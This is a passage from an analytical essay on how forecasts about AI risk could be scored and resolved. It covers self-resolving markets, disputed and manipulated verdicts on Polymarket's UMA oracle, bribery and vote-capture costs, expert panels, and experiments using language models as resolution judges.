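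The market still has an uninformative equilibrium, in which everyone repeats the previous report. But repeating a report doesn't improve on it, so nobody earns anything, except perhaps the first participant. This is an advantage over the Halloween game, where false agreement paid best. However, in a variant that scores each participant against someone a fixed, even number of places later, participants can alternate between 0% and 100%. Each then appears to correct a terrible forecast, and her report exactly matches the one she is scored against, so the formula gives her an infinite payment. Scoring everyone against the same final report limits how much the organizers can lose.

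### Independent evidence from people who read the same papers

The proof makes strong assumptions. Participants must be perfectly rational, care only about their average payment, and start from the same beliefs about how everyone's evidence relates to the answer. Different evidence must lead to different forecasts, so that later participants can work out what an earlier one knew from their forecast. Each person's evidence must also be independent of everyone else's once the true answer is given, which lets two people's evidence agree because it reflects the truth but rules out their being misled by the same mistake.

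AI experts probably couldn't supply 52 such signals about a question like whether a safeguard prevented a disaster. They read many of the same papers, use the same benchmarks and listen to the same few people with inside knowledge. If 52 experts all rely on one company's safety report, the final forecaster has one piece of evidence, and any error in the report will affect all 52 forecasts. By the formula for panels, even an unlimited number of forecasters would be worth 52 independent ones only if the correlation between their errors were below 2%.

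Recruiting more experts of the same kind would therefore help very little. Organizers would do better to recruit people with separate sources of evidence, such as insurance analysts, hospital security staff or investigators who follow criminal forums, or to commission new tests and give the results to different participants. Even then, 52 independent sources of evidence may not exist for some questions, and a question of definition may have no true answer.

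Participants may also not know how much their evidence overlaps. Osipov and Osipov (2026) show how much this can matter in *Collective intelligence in science*. Their example can be applied to a case where a company withheld an AI model and no attack came. Suppose three explanations seem equally likely: withholding the model prevented an attack, nobody intended to attack, or the attackers would have failed even with the model. The first is true. One expert can rule out the second explanation and another can rule out the third, so together they could prove that withholding the model worked.

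If the experts exchange only probabilities, each reports 50%. If they then realize that they have ruled out different explanations, both move to 100%. If each thinks the other has ruled out the same one, they stay at 50%. If they consider every degree of overlap equally likely, they arrive at about 69%. The experts have the same evidence in all three cases, and a policymaker who sees only the final number cannot tell which case produced it.

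Osipov and Osipov propose combining a play-money market with a chat. When trading ends, a random draw decides whether yes or no shares pay, and the chance of yes equals the final price. An expert who can rule out an explanation can buy yes shares, post her proof in the chat, and profit when the price rises. Readers then get the evidence as well as the price. Osipov and Osipov cite an earlier experiment where traders in ordinary markets had to work out the order in which three genes activate one another. When traders could learn about each other's evidence only from prices, the market failed to combine it in half the cases. When all the evidence was public, the final price was almost exactly right every time.

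The chat is a clear improvement for evidence that others can check. It is less reliable for arguments about what criminals would have done, because a persuasive but wrong argument also moves the price, and the person who made it will face no penalty from later events.

*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), a paper on ways to reward useful information, calls the self-resolving market promising but raises similar worries about its assumptions. Two of these assumptions are especially relevant to AI. The first is that participants don't care what the market forecasts, but an AI company's employees might want a low forecast of risk and campaigners a high one. The second is that the forecasts don't affect the outcome, but a government might respond to a high forecast with new rules. The paper also notes that the final trader has a lot of power, since her report determines everyone else's payment.

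### Experiments with markets and proxy scores

Researchers have tested simpler markets that pay participants according to the closing price, without the protections of the 2023 design. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams argue that Keynes's beauty contest may not be a problem in practice. Under their "face value" hypothesis, traders who need to coordinate look for something they have all noticed. The only thing they are certain to have all noticed is the question, so they may settle into answering it honestly. In their experiment, trading was similar in closing-price and ordinary markets, but six participants were too few to show much.

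*Self-resolving Information Markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2020) reported a larger test. People recruited online saw balls drawn from an urn and traded on the share of black balls in it. Markets that paid traders according to the market's own closing price were practically as accurate as markets that paid according to the true share. This supports the face-value hypothesis, but Lehmann notes that very few participants passed a test of whether they understood the rules. Some may not have realized that their market was unusual. The urn also gave traders an obvious honest answer to coordinate on, while in a market on AI risk the most obvious answer might be a famous person's estimate.

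An earlier experiment by Slamka and colleagues (2012) compared an ordinary market with three self-resolving markets, which paid according to their own prices. The self-resolving markets were only slightly less accurate. However, the experiment had only 78 participants across the four groups, and none of the self-resolving markets beat random guessing on yes-or-no questions. An experiment can't test how well a market combines people's knowledge if the participants know almost nothing about the subject.

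Organizers have also used closing prices to settle a market that was meant to pay according to real results. Psychologists had bet on which published findings would hold up when other laboratories repeated the experiments. The repeat experiments took much longer than planned, so the organizers paid according to the final prices, and none of the participants objected. Those prices later proved right for 75% of the findings. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results, so this case does not show how they would have behaved if they had known that the final prices would determine their payments.

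The more recent experiments that Lehmann reviews are somewhat encouraging. In 2025 Atanasov and colleagues tested proxy scoring on low-probability events, scoring each forecaster against a combination of other people's forecasts. This made forecasts more accurate than offering no reward for accuracy, and worked about as well as the Brier score. The result is one of the most relevant for AI risk, where probabilities are often low, but the researchers could compare the methods only because the events had known outcomes.

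Another 2025 experiment, by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, tested how payment affects effort. Participants guessed which of two boxes of colored marbles was the correct one, and could see a marble from it if they first did some extra unpaid work. Those paid for being right did the most extra work and those paid a flat fee did the least. Participants who bet on other people's answers were in between, and the work improved their guesses. The researchers had explained the payments in full, so the experiment tested the method itself and not a promise that honesty pays. But a separate 2025 experiment with a very similar bet found no effect on honesty.

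Lehmann concludes that these methods "cannot be recommended *yet*" for use in science, policy or business, because the evidence is sparse and weak. He mainly blames their complexity, since an incentive can't guide people who don't understand it. His conclusion seems right wherever an important decision would depend on the resulting number. Using the methods to motivate forecasters on questions that would otherwise carry no reward is less risky, if readers know that the forecasts were scored only against other forecasts.

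Some designs rely less on circular payments. Srinivasan and colleagues note that organizers who have *k* trusted forecasters can place them at the end of the market. Earlier participants then know that honest people will judge them, much as Bob and Charlie know that Anna will. This brings back the expert panel and its shared errors, but the panel can judge immediately and use everything the earlier forecasters reported.

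In 2023, Atanasov and colleagues suggested combining the two kinds of score, using real outcomes for resolved questions and proxy scores for the rest. In data from two past tournaments, the combined rating identified skilled forecasters earlier than their records on resolved questions did. The advantage shrank as more questions resolved, so the method is most useful when few answers are known, as with long-term AI forecasts. But the proxy scores alone predicted later accuracy extremely well in one tournament and hardly at all in the other, and the researchers do not explain why.

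## Disputed and manipulated verdicts on forecasting platforms

Forecasting and betting websites resolve thousands of questions a month, often with money at stake. Most of the answers are easy to observe, but some require judgment. Those cases show what people will do to influence a judge when they would profit from a particular verdict.

### Who decides, and how an appeal runs

On Metaculus, a forecasting site without betting, staff resolve the questions. Forecasters who disagree can argue in the comments, and staff can change the resolution or annul the question, in which case nobody's forecast counts. For important questions without an obvious source for the answer, Metaculus can name one or more judges in advance. Good Judgment Open, which grew out of the research project that identified the first superforecasters, works similarly. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2024),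 staff make the final decision at their sole discretion and may post a clarification or void a question.

On Manifold, a play-money site, whoever creates a question also resolves it and may bet on it. Users who think a creator has cheated or disappeared can appeal to moderators, who can overrule the creator.

Kalshi, a federally regulated US betting exchange, resolves its markets internally. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a staff member with good judgment applies the criteria. *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026), an investigation for Barron's, reports that Kalshi keeps the final say on all its markets. Kalshi told Devor that it tries to prevent disputes by writing contracts that cover every possible scenario.

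Polymarket's international site, which handles most of its trading, leaves disputes to outsiders. Its oracle, the procedure that tells the market which outcome to pay, works as follows:

1. Somebody proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit.
2. Anyone can dispute the proposal within about two hours by putting down a deposit of their own. If nobody does, the outcome stands.
3. A first dispute cancels the proposal and starts a new round. As the trading site NexusFi explains, this keeps one frivolous objection from holding up an obvious answer.
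4. A second dispute sends the question to the holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. They vote over two to four days, with one vote for each token they have committed, and voters on the losing side forfeit some tokens to the winning side.

Polymarket cannot overrule the vote, but it can issue clarifications during voting. Its newer US platform doesn't use UMA. The company has also planned its own token, which might replace UMA votes, according to The Paypers' *Polymarket overhauls exchange infrastructure, launches USDC-backed Polymarket USD token*. But the two-dispute procedure was still in use in December 2026, when EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) reported a new case.

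### How often people contest a verdict

*Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the best count of Polymarket disputes, using the platform's public blockchain records up to September 1, 2026. It counts 4,334 disputes and 2.12 million proposed outcomes, or about one dispute per 490 proposed outcomes. Similarly, Polymarket told Barron's that 0.21% of its markets had reached a UMA vote over the previous year. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) puts the share of disputed proposals at 1.5%, but the blockchain count is better evidence for Polymarket.

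The rate is low partly because most of the questions are easy. Jia and colleagues classified about 600,000 markets as sports or cryptocurrency, which a final score or a price usually settles, and only about 47,000 as politics. Politics made up roughly 7% of the markets in their five largest categories, but 20% of the disputed events that Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) collected up to October 2025 for *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* The two samples cover different periods, so the comparison is rough.

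Disputes also tend to involve a lot of money. Wen and colleagues counted $972 million of trading in all disputed events up to October 2025. Disputes are becoming more frequent. Devor reports 354 UMA votes on Polymarket questions in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier.

Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*). Staff may annul a question that nobody has disputed, so this isn't a dispute rate. But 8% is a better starting guess for questions about AI than Polymarket's 0.2%, because fewer Metaculus questions are settled by a score or a price. Even 8% is probably too low for unverifiable questions, since Metaculus writes its questions to have observable answers.

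Reversals are harder to count, and they are known only from individual cases. In 2024 nearly all UMA voters decided that Donald Trump's son Barron had probably not been involved in a cryptocurrency called DJT. CoinDesk's *Uma Protocol* notes that Polymarket thought the evidence of his involvement was conclusive. Polymarket could not change the verdict, so it refunded traders.

### A minerals deal, a suit and a bitcoin sale

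The best-documented disputes are about politics and business, not AI, but they turn on the kinds of judgment that AI questions require.

In early 2025, people traded about $7 million on Polymarket over whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. UMA voters ruled that it had, although the two governments did not sign a deal until April 30. The question's wording left some room for a yes, because news reports in February had said the two sides had agreed on terms. Critics accused a single holder of casting five million UMA tokens, about a quarter of the vote, through three accounts. CoinDesk identified a holder, BornTooLate.Eth, who had gathered more than 1.3 million tokens to attack the market, but reported that nobody seemed to have made much money. Polymarket accepted that the verdict contradicted users' expectations but gave no refunds.

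In 2025, Polymarket traders bet on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit in public between May 22 and June 30. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. The market's rules relied on a consensus of credible reporting, and the BBC and the New York Post called the outfit a suit, according to a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*. Other people objected that he wore no tie and that the pieces did not match. Traders proposed and disputed both answers, and holders of UMA tokens voted no. The market had attracted $242 million of trading, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, while all UMA tokens together were worth $95 million. The ten largest voters held tokens equal to about 30% of the usual turnout.

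A dispute in June 2026 was about whether an event counts if it is not made public in time. Polymarket users had traded more than $60 million on whether Strategy, a company with large bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin by May 31. On June 1 the company disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins, worth about $2.5 million, between May 26 and May 31. According to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026), Polymarket told voters that nothing had confirmed a sale within the period, and that later confirmation did not qualify. Traders who had bet on yes replied that the rules depended on when the company sold, not when it disclosed the sale. The voters sided with Polymarket, with 98.6% of the voting power for no, as reported in The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

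During the dispute, a share that would pay $1 on a yes verdict cost 12 cents, even though everyone already knew that Strategy had sold bitcoin in May. The 12% was a forecast of how the voters would rule, rather than the probability that the sale had happened, which was close to 100%.

An even larger dispute followed two weeks later. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a set of contracts on whether the United States and Iran would make permanent peace. The two countries had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. According to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal*, the June 15 contract required an agreement that clearly signaled a "lasting end to hostilities". More than 99% of the voting power backed yes while the vote was under way, and yes won.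 Losing bettors told the Israeli news site Calcalist that the parties had signed nothing until June 17, and that before the deadline Iran had spoken only of a 60-day extension for negotiating a final ceasefire. Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket's Iran deal ruling* reports that some threatened to sue.

UMA voters lose tokens if they end up in the minority, so someone who privately thinks an answer is 60% likely to be correct will vote for it if they expect nearly everyone else to. The same rule can produce a 99% vote for a wrong answer. The margin is therefore a poor measure of how strong the evidence was.

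### The people who vote

In May 2026, Wall Street Journal reporters Osipovich and Kessler (2026) examined UMA voters in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*. According to Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, they found that at least 60% of active UMA voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and that the ten largest wallets held more than half the votes in most disputes. In about a fifth of disputes, at least one voter had money on the outcome.

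Devor found a much higher rate. In a random sample of 50 votes, 36 included voters with active bets on the question. Chance alone can't explain the difference, because this sample implies a true rate of very roughly 60% to 85%. The two investigations probably covered different periods or matched voters with bettors differently.

In all 36 cases, these voters voted the way they had bet. This alone does not show bias, because an honest person would also bet on the answer she believes and vote for it. Stronger evidence would be a voter who interprets similar rules differently depending on which side she has bet on. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the conflicted votes had not changed any results. That may be true of votes with a 98% majority, although a large holder can also affect a result by leading others to expect that result.

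A voter known as Scout, who bet on the questions he judged, lost his place in a prominent UMA voting group over allegations of manipulation. He defended such betting to the Journal, arguing that the alternative to traders with a conflict of interest was voters who knew nothing. His argument is self-serving, but organizers who appoint experts to judge AI safeguards face a similar choice.

### What it costs to capture a vote

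UMA's designers intended that buying enough tokens to corrupt a vote would cost more than any possible profit from doing so. One can estimate whether it does from Betmoar's *UMA Disputed Markets Dashboard*, a third-party website that tracks the votes. In May 2026, holders had committed 19.7 million tokens to voting, and a verdict needed the support of 12.81 million, or 65%. At the market price of about 51 cents each, that many tokens were worth $6.5 million.

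An outsider would need more than that, because new tokens also raise the total. Let *T* be the number of tokens already committed and *a* the share of them that will support the attacker's answer anyway. The number of new tokens needed is

*x* = *T* · (0.65 − *a*) / 0.35.

An attacker can force a false answer to an ambiguous question for far less money than to a clear one, because more voters are likely to favor that answer already. If nobody else supports the false answer, the attacker needs 36.6 million tokens, worth $18.7 million. That is about 40% of all the tokens in circulation, so buying them would push the price up sharply. The attacker needs 14.1 million tokens ($7.2 million) if 40% of voters already favor the answer, and 2.8 million ($1.4 million) if 60% do.

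The purchase price also overstates the cost, because the attacker can sell the tokens afterward. Suppose he buys $18.7 million worth and the scandal reduces their value by 30%, a loss of $5.6 million. He could recover this by buying seven million shares in the false answer at an average of 20 cents and collecting $1 for each, if he found people willing to sell him that many at that price. Reported trading volumes are a poor guide to whether he could, because the same share can change hands many times and only the bets still open at the end can be won. Seven million shares would be impossible to find in most Polymarket markets but perhaps not in the largest.

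Existing large holders don't have to buy any tokens. In the Betmoar snapshot, taken during a vote, 22 of the 362 voters had cast 94.6% of the votes so far. A handful of people could reach 65% by agreeing to vote together, and they would risk only a fall in the value of their own tokens. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports that a lawsuit filed in 2026 alleges that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation. But neither the verdict on Zelensky's suit nor the bitcoin verdict needed a conspiracy, because the rules gave honest voters some reason to vote as they did.

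### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

A cheaper attack does not require the attacker to hold tokens. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described this "P + epsilon" attack in 2015. It works on any system that pays judges a reward *P* for voting with the majority. The attacker promises to pay everyone who votes for the false answer slightly more than *P*, but only if the false answer loses.

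Suppose the true answer is yes, the reward is $10 and the promised bribe is $11. A voter then faces these payments:

| Her vote | If yes wins | If no wins |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (true) | $10 | $0 |
| No (false) | $11, from the attacker | $10 |

Voting no pays more whichever answer wins, so if all the voters care only about money and believe the attacker's promise, they all vote no. The false answer wins, the system pays the voters their ordinary rewards, and the attacker pays nothing. The attacker still needs enough money to make the promise believable. With 101 voters, at most 50 can vote no and still lose, so he has to set aside $550.

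Taking deposits from losing voters increases the money an attacker must set aside. If a voter in the minority also forfeits $20, the bribe has to rise to $31 and the sum set aside to $1,550. But the attacker still gets all of it back if the attack succeeds.

The attack fails if enough voters care about the truth or expect others to refuse. The attacker also needs proof of how people voted. UMA voters submit sealed votes and reveal them after voting ends, so others cannot copy them. But the revealed votes are on a public blockchain, where a program could check them and pay the bribes automatically. The bribe would be unenforceable if ballots were secret and voters could not prove how they voted, even if they wanted to. Paying judges a flat fee would also stop the attack in this form, because the attacker could no longer use the system's own reward to pay them and would have to pay an ordinary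 bribe himself.

### Influence without a bribe

In the disputes of 2025 and 2026, people mostly tried to influence votes by talking. UMA voters debate each case in a public chatroom. In March 2026, people traded $12 million on whether Trump would talk to China's president, Xi Jinping, that month. When asked two weeks into the Iran war, Trump said he had spoken to Xi about it, but Chinese state media never confirmed a conversation. Then, according to Devor, a voter with about 10% of the voting power announced in the chatroom that he would vote yes, and the price of yes rose as high as 96.5% without any fresh news. After Polymarket published a clarification that credible reporting had not reached a consensus, dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved to no.

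A sealed ballot did not help here, because the voter revealed his vote voluntarily. The platform's clarification probably had even more influence, since every voter could infer from it which answer the others would now expect. Reticulating's *Polymarket Isn’t a Prediction Market for the Real World* describes a similar case about the release of a suicide note by Jeffrey Epstein, in which Polymarket issued a clarification after the votes had gone overwhelmingly to yes. Voters have to take such updates into account, so they may judge by rules that did not exist when people placed their bets. Polymarket can even have its own interest in a market, as in the dispute over whether it would launch its US platform in 2025, covered in Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025).

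Some traders forecast how the judges will rule instead of what will happen. A trader quoted in *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds* said that he bets on how UMA will rule. Anyone can do the same because trading continues during disputes. Jia and colleagues found 2,358 disputed markets, and people kept trading in 2,347 of them in the day after the dispute. The news site DL News found that prominent members of one private trading chat had won thousands of dollars on disputed markets and rarely lost. Their winnings could reflect skill at predicting the voters or skill at persuading them.

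Forecasts can also sway the judges who resolve them. PolymarketGuide's *All Precedents*, an unofficial archive of past rulings, notes that voters may resolve a market early if it is trading near 99.8%. The price is then part of the evidence for the verdict it is supposed to predict.

How much harm this does depends on how much weight the judge gives to the forecast. Suppose that a judge who saw no forecasts would say yes with probability *a*, and that she gives weight *w* to a published forecast *m*. The probability of a yes verdict is then

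*q* = (1 − *w*)·*a* + *w*·*m*.

If *a* is 30%, *w* is one half and the published forecast is 60%, the probability of a yes is 45%. Forecasters who understand this will lower their forecast to 45%, which reduces the probability to 37.5%, and further rounds bring it back toward 30%. The error therefore fades if the judge gives the forecast only part of the weight and forecasters know her well and can keep revising. Each round removes only a tenth of the error if *w* is 0.9, and none of it if *w* is 1, because the probability of a yes then equals whatever forecast is published. The correction can also be stopped by someone with enough money to hold the published number at 60%, or by an organizer who publishes one forecast and never updates it.

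### Which defenses would have worked

The most obvious defense is to fix the rules in advance. All these markets had written rules, but nobody had specified whether a bitcoin sale counts if the company discloses it a day late. Even careful general policies can leave that open. Good Judgment Open closes questions according to when events happen, not when the media report them, which favors counting the sale, but it normally relies on evidence available when the question closes, which favors excluding it. The rules for the market on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election mentioned both official information and credible reporting. According to a16z crypto, the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud, so the two sources conflicted.

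A more specific resolution rule can introduce new errors. One contract on the end of a US government shutdown used the date shown on a federal agency's website. The president signed the funding bill on November 12, but the website changed on November 13, so people who correctly predicted the date lost. Another contract used an online map to determine who controlled territory in Ukraine, and someone allegedly edited the map.

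Disputes are also hard to predict from a question's rules. Wen and colleagues gave four language models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket events, half of which were later disputed, and asked them to identify the disputed ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models may have been poor at the task, but the researchers' explanation is plausible: disputes mostly arise from events and conflicting reports that the rule-writers did not foresee.

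Deposits discourage careless proposals and objections, but a few hundred dollars won't deter anyone with a million-dollar bet. In August 2025, UMA announced that it would let only approved addresses propose outcomes, while anyone could still dispute them. According to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*, inexperienced proposers had often lost their deposits and delayed markets by up to four days. The change should reduce mistakes in simple cases, but the same token holders still decide the difficult ones.

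Staged appeals have a similar limitation. On Polymarket, a first dispute only restarts the process, and a second goes to a vote that no higher body reviews. An appeal protects against a captured vote only if different people, chosen in a different way, hear it.

Choosing judges at random works well if the pool is large and nobody dominates it. In the Betmoar snapshot, a lottery weighted by tokens would draw all five members of a panel from the 22 largest voters about 76% of the time. Giving every account an equal chance would not help, since one anonymous person can open many accounts. An expert panel has an advantage because its organizers know who the members are. They can draw five names from a list of a hundred after the forecasts are in and keep the names secret until the verdict, so that nobody knows whom to lobby.

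### Manifold and the questions nobody can check

Manifold allows almost any question, including many with no observable answer. Some creators promise to resolve to the market's own closing price, a simple version of the self-resolving market. Traders can easily exploit this rule. A trader who pushes the price from 40% to 60% just before closing pays about 50 cents a share on average and receives 60 cents, so she profits whether or not she knows anything about the question. An unpredictable closing time makes this riskier because others may trade after her.

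Participants could determine the outcome of "Whales vs. Minnows", a prediction market that a user named Isaac King created in 2023. It would resolve to YES if traders held at least 10,000 times as many YES shares as there were people holding NO shares. Each additional person with a single NO share therefore canceled 10,000 YES shares. At half a unit of play money per share, those YES shares would cost about 5,000 units, while a newcomer could buy one NO share with the free play money that came with an account. The wording was precise and anyone could check the count, but to forecast the result, traders had to estimate how much one side would spend and how many friends the other side could recruit.

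Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that AGI will probably kill everyone, opened a market on what the reason will be if AGI turns out okay. Traders choose from a long list of explanations. "Okay" means that humanity achieves at least 20% of the value of the best attainable future, and that people now alive don't die or suffer some other awful fate. Because the question applies only if people survive, it avoids the problem that nobody can collect a bet on extinction. But nobody can observe the reason for a good outcome, so the judge would have to decide what would have happened without each proposed cause. Several explanations could also be true at once, even though their prices have to add up to 100%.

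Traders also have little reason to wait for the verdict. Suppose a trader is certain that an explanation priced at 50% will win in 20 years. Buying it would double her play money, a return of 3.5% a year, and she can earn more by betting on next month's news. She will buy only if she expects other traders to pay more for the same explanation soon. The prices therefore mostly reflect which explanations traders expect to become popular, and they would be a poor guide for deciding which safety research to fund.

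### From token holders to expert panels

An expert panel on AI risk is harder to buy than a UMA vote, because strangers cannot buy a seat. But the panel is smaller (three votes decide a panel of five), and the stakes outside the forecasting contest may be much larger. If a regulator would drop an expensive requirement after a verdict that a safeguard had prevented nothing, an AI company could gain far more from that verdict than any forecaster could. Without bribing anyone, the company could fund a judge's research, offer her a job later, or choose which internal records the panel sees. The edited map of Ukraine is the closest parallel, because changing what the map showed did not require influencing a judge. Organizers can reduce this risk by storing copies of the evidence when the forecasts are made and by requiring more than one source.

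They should also pay judges a flat fee rather than reward them for agreeing with the majority, so that judges have no direct financial reason to follow one another. Judges may still conform to protect their reputations, since an expert who alone declares that a past year was extremely dangerous may lose standing among colleagues, much as a UMA voter in the minority loses tokens. Keeping individual verdicts secret would protect her, but it would also make it harder to hold a careless or biased judge to account.

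The LEAP survey, in which panelists predict how their own panel will vote in 2030, has a mild version of the conflict of interest that Barron's found among UMA voters. A panelist who predicted a large vote for rapid progress will get a slightly better score if she votes for it herself. One vote hardly matters on a large panel, but it could decide the outcome on a panel of five. The organizers could remove this incentive by appointing judges who made no forecasts, or by leaving each panelist's own vote out of the result used to score her.

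## AI systems as judges

An AI judge avoids some of the weaknesses of token holders and experts. Nobody can fund its research or offer it a job, and it can answer a thousand simple questions for less than the cost of an hour of an expert's time. Organizers can have a current model look up the answer after a question closes, name a particular model and prompt when the question opens, or write a rule now for choosing a future model. Looking up answers is the best tested of these methods, but it only works if the model can find the answer somewhere.

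### Looking up the answer

Platforms have been cautious about letting AI resolve questions. In 2025 UMA's developers announced the Optimistic Truth Bot, an AI system that recommends how Polymarket questions should resolve. It ran alongside the human proposers and posted its recommendations on the social network X, but did not submit them to the oracle. The developers hoped to connect it directly once it became more accurate. According to UMA, Polymarket also added AI commentary to help traders understand a market, from the search company Perplexity in August 2024 and later from xAI's Grok.

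In December 2023, Metaculus asked by what year AI would resolve the site's own yes-or-no questions. The answer for 2025 was no, and forecasters have put the chance at 71% for 2030 and 87% for 2035.

Chainlink Labs, a company that builds oracles for blockchains, had OpenAI's GPT-4o resolve 1,660 Polymarket markets whose outcomes were known. The table combines its results with figures for UMA, as given in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, and in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*.

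| Who answered | Which markets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All 1,660 | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o | Sports | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o | Politics and cryptocurrency | 84–85% |
| UMA's bot | All | about 90% |
| UMA's bot | Sports and asset prices | 99.3% |
| People proposing answers to UMA | All | 98.2% |

GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer ones should do better. The differences between kinds of market are more informative than the overall score. The models almost never made mistakes when a league or an exchange had published the result, but GPT-4o was wrong about one time in seven on politics and cryptocurrency, where it more often had to interpret a rule or weigh conflicting reports.

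### Questions that AI both wrote and resolved

Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch used newer models for a larger task, which was to write forecasting questions in the autumn of 2025 and then resolve them in January 2026.

The system started from 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. An AI agent that could search the web drafted up to seven rough questions from each text, and another agent added precise criteria, which produced 14,073 questions. More agents then checked these, and the system kept only those that received the top rating for quality, clarity and how certain the checker was that an AI agent could resolve them automatically. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about one in nine. One asked whether New Zealand would formally recognize a Palestinian state by the end of the year, and another whether at least eight F-16 fighters would arrive in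 Bulgaria.

To resolve the questions, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro each searched for the answer. If they disagreed, a fourth agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, broke the tie. The system resolved 436 questions as yes and 1,058 as no, and annulled five.

An expert forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes for each, and found four errors. To turn this into an error rate, the researchers assumed beforehand that every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. Under that assumption, the best estimate after *k* errors in *n* questions is

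(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The paper's figure of about 95% accuracy comes from four errors in 100 questions, which give an error rate of (4+1)/(100+2), or 4.9%. The expert also decided that three of the 100 questions should have been annulled. The same calculation gives (3+1)/(100+2), or 3.9%, so about 96% of the questions count as sound.

A sample of 100 leaves both figures uncertain. The error rate could plausibly be from 1.6% to 9.8%, and the share of unsound questions from 1.1% to 8.4%. The second range includes 8%, the share of questions that Metaculus has annulled, so the sample doesn't establish that the system writes sounder questions than people do. Professional forecasters who read 149 of the questions in advance rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and another 16.8% as trivial or uninteresting.

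Good Judgment's *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions* criticizes questions that chatbots wrote about the war in Ukraine. Some of Gemini's questions required exact casualty counts and positions to the kilometer, which people can't simply look up. Claude wrote one about a 50% change in sanctions without explaining how to measure sanctions. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, so it has an interest in finding fault with chatbots' questions, but the defects are real. Bosse and colleagues used separate agents to filter out such questions.

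Two of the four errors were wrong answers, one in each direction. In the other two, the system answered a question it should have annulled because the required data were unavailable. It annulled only one of the three such questions in the sample. Without the tiebreaker it would have annulled none, because all five annulments in the full set came from Claude. Gemini tended to accept a snippet from a search page without checking that the source was allowed.

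One question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list any new road-safety grants on its website in the last weeks of 2025. Gemini based its answer on the page having been updated during that period. Depending on its prompt, Claude either recognized that the current page couldn't settle the question or found archived copies from the right dates.

The agents had particular trouble establishing that something had not happened. If the United States had attacked Greenland, everyone would have heard, so a lack of reports is good evidence that it didn't. But a government office could add five Venezuelan names to a sanctions list without much news coverage. To rule that out, the agents needed to search the list itself. Instead, they took the lack of search results as a no.

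### When there is nothing to look up

The system kept a question only if a checker could "very certainly" see an agent resolving it. The 95% accuracy was therefore measured only on questions judged to have a findable answer, which would exclude questions such as whether a safeguard prevented a disaster.

No one could repeat the accuracy check on unverifiable risk questions either. The expert could mark the system's answers because 13 minutes of careful searching was usually enough to find the right answer. If an expert and an AI system disagree about what criminals would have done with a withheld model, searching will not show which of them is wrong.

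The missed annulments are especially worrying because "the evidence does not settle this" will often be the right verdict on an unverifiable question. Gemini's agents tended not to give that verdict even when a website was missing the data. A judge with the same tendency would answer yes or no about every past risk, and readers would have no sign that the evidence was weak.

The expert's sample contained one false yes among roughly 70 questions whose answer was no, a false-alarm rate of about 1.4%, and one missed yes among about 30 whose answer was yes, a hit rate of about 97%. If those error rates did carry over, and 1% of cases were real near-catastrophes, the judge would return a yes in 2.4% of cases, and nearly six in ten of those verdicts would be false alarms. A single false yes is far too little evidence for estimating the false-alarm rate, and the true rate might be several times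 higher or lower.

Measuring an AI judge's error rate more precisely would be cheap. A precise estimate requires roughly 1,800 test cases, which would take a person 390 hours at 13 minutes each. UMA's bot cost about half a cent per question, so it could judge them all for about $9, and even a much more thorough system would be affordable. Organizers could mix cases with known answers among the unanswerable ones and count the judge's mistakes. They would still have to assume that the judge errs equally often on both kinds, but they could choose test cases that make this assumption more reasonable, such as counterfactuals in simulated worlds.

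### Fixing the model and the prompt in advance

a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* proposes naming the judge before anyone bets. The author is Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford who works with the research lab of a16z, a venture capital firm also known as Andreessen Horowitz. He wrote it after the US government shutdown that ended in November 2025. The firm's funds invest in crypto companies and in Kalshi, so it could profit if prediction markets grow, and Hall presents the resolution of disputes as one of the main obstacles to their growth.

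A market's creator would specify the exact version of a language model, the exact prompt and the sources the model may consult. A record on a blockchain would prove that nobody had changed these choices later. Traders could inspect them and stay out of the market if they disliked them. When the market closed, the model would run with that prompt, and its answer would determine who gets paid.

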